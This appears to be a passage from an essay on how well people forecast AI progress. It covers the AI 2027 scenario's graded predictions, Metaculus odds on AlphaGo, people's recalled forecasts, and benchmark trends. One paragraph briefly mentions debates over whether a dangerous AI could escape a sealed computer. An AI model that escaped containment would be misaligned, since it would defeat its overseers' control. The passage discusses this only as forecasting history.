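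In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario in February and found that progress on the quantities they had predicted was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. By July they put it nearer 75 percent, so a year of progress in the scenario was taking about 16 months. They had expected models to score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of the scenario.

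The 65 percent figure comes from grouping similar predictions. Giving every prediction equal weight instead produces an average pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. On any of these figures, a scenario that many readers considered wild overestimated the pace of progress by a smaller factor than many sober forecasts underestimated it. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts he checked.

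Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 settled questions about AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The underestimates in Todd's scoring may therefore reflect a period of unusually rapid progress, and someone who responded by doubling every forecast could easily overestimate progress in the next period.

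### What people remember expecting

Nobody seems to have published a study that asks people to recall their forecasts about AI and compares their answers with what they wrote at the time. Such a study would be much easier to do for AI than for older technologies, since thousands of dated forecasts are online and most of the forecasters are alive. For now there are only scattered statements, some of which can be compared with a written record.

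After Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had surprised people like Christiano, someone looked up the forecasts on Metaculus, whose users tended to share Christiano's views. Before most people had heard of AlphaGo, the median forecast gave about a 30 percent chance that a computer would beat a top Go player in 2016. Just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol that March, forecasters gave it a 64 percent chance of winning, so its victory amounted to only about 0.6 bits of surprise. People who remember the match as a complete surprise may be remembering what they expected before they knew AlphaGo existed.

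The other two systems, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, are harder to score. From early 2019, Metaculus forecasters gave more than an 80 percent chance that a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes would come by 2031. AlphaFold 2 achieved something close to that in 2020, so the forecasters had expected the breakthrough but probably not so soon. No forecast on the site clearly described what made GPT-3 impressive. These records can't confirm or refute Yudkowsky's claim.

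Christiano later had to explain his Olympiad forecast because the people betting on it disagreed about whether AI had to succeed before the 2025 contest or by the end of the year. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled that he started below 4 percent and moved up to 8 after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. His 2022 post gives the same final figure and the same reason for the change, but he could have reread it before answering, so the match is poor evidence about unaided memory. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey of 421 people, avoided relying on memory by registering her predictions on 13 December 2024 and then checking them in Planned Obsolescence.

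Other recollections are much looser. After ChatGPT appeared, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told an interviewer he had once felt that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. He was a well-known sceptic, so this is believable, but a feeling recalled later can't be scored like a forecast.

Lukas Gloor's *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes two developments he failed to foresee and later felt he could have. One was that a product like ChatGPT would make the public and politicians take the risks of AI seriously. The other was that companies would routinely connect early general-purpose AI to the internet. People had argued for years about whether a dangerous AI could escape from a sealed computer, but he knew of nobody who had pointed out that companies might never seal it in.

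Gloor admits that this may be hindsight bias. He doesn't claim to have expected either development, so he may remember his own forecast accurately, but his sense of how foreseeable the developments were may have changed. He thinks forecasters concentrate on a narrow measure, such as how capable AI is, and forget that the world will react as the measure rises. His explanation is plausible, but having an easy explanation for a past event also makes it feel predictable.

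One reader replied that he had always had something like this in mind. He had a "distinct memory" of writing comments that financial incentives would lead companies to release AI anyway, but could not find them. He did find a 2015 paper and a 2018 book chapter in which he had made much the same argument, though he acknowledged that they lacked details such as how companies now release models. Another reader had bought the book and read a good part of it without noticing the chapter. So at least one person had foreseen what Gloor missed, but people who cared about the subject still did not know that he had.

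### Does underestimating a trend count as evidence for jumps?

Forecasters can be badly wrong even when progress has no sudden jumps, as specialists were about the cost of solar power. Todd thinks many of his own errors happened this way. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued.

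He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. On a steady curve, he writes, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. One way to put low and high scores on the same scale is to use odds:

odds = share of problems solved / share not solved

The best published score on FrontierMath was 2 percent until OpenAI announced its o3 model at the end of 2024, which scored 24 percent. If we start from 2 percent, the odds of a correct answer multiplied by about 34 during 2025 and by another 23 in the first nine months of 2026, which is fast but fairly steady. If we start from 24 percent, the odds only about doubled in 2025 and then multiplied by 23, which looks like a sudden acceleration. The same scores could therefore be used to argue for a smooth trend or a jump, but the choice of starting point doesn't change how wrong Todd's forecast was.

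Other results favour the smooth trend. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimates the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete at least 80 percent of the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. According to Todd, most forecasters expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it got there in April. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the same measure was rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from their April 2025 model, although a graph they had published by mistake showed a much faster rise. In the 2022 tournament, too, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

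If the September solution holds up, it came about 28 years before the researchers' expected date of 2054. That gap would measure the error in their forecast but not the size of any jump, because there was no earlier rate of solving famous problems from which to calculate a discontinuity.

Christiano wrote in advance that an Olympiad gold might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, which implies that he thought the gold was a little over twice as likely if a sudden takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. He reasoned that it would show progress depending on engineering effort and on what people chose to work on, instead of on gradual increases in model size. But he also wrote that the result would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had worked on proving theorems, or about extending trends, because there was almost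 no trend to extend. AI had also reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, so the gold was at least not a leap from nothing.

The increase in speed around 2024 is better evidence of a break than any of these missed forecasts. AI Impacts' method might not record it as a discontinuity, as with any move to a steeper curve. But the faster pace could soon put AI years ahead of the old trend, and forecasters who waited to see whether it would last underestimated what came next.
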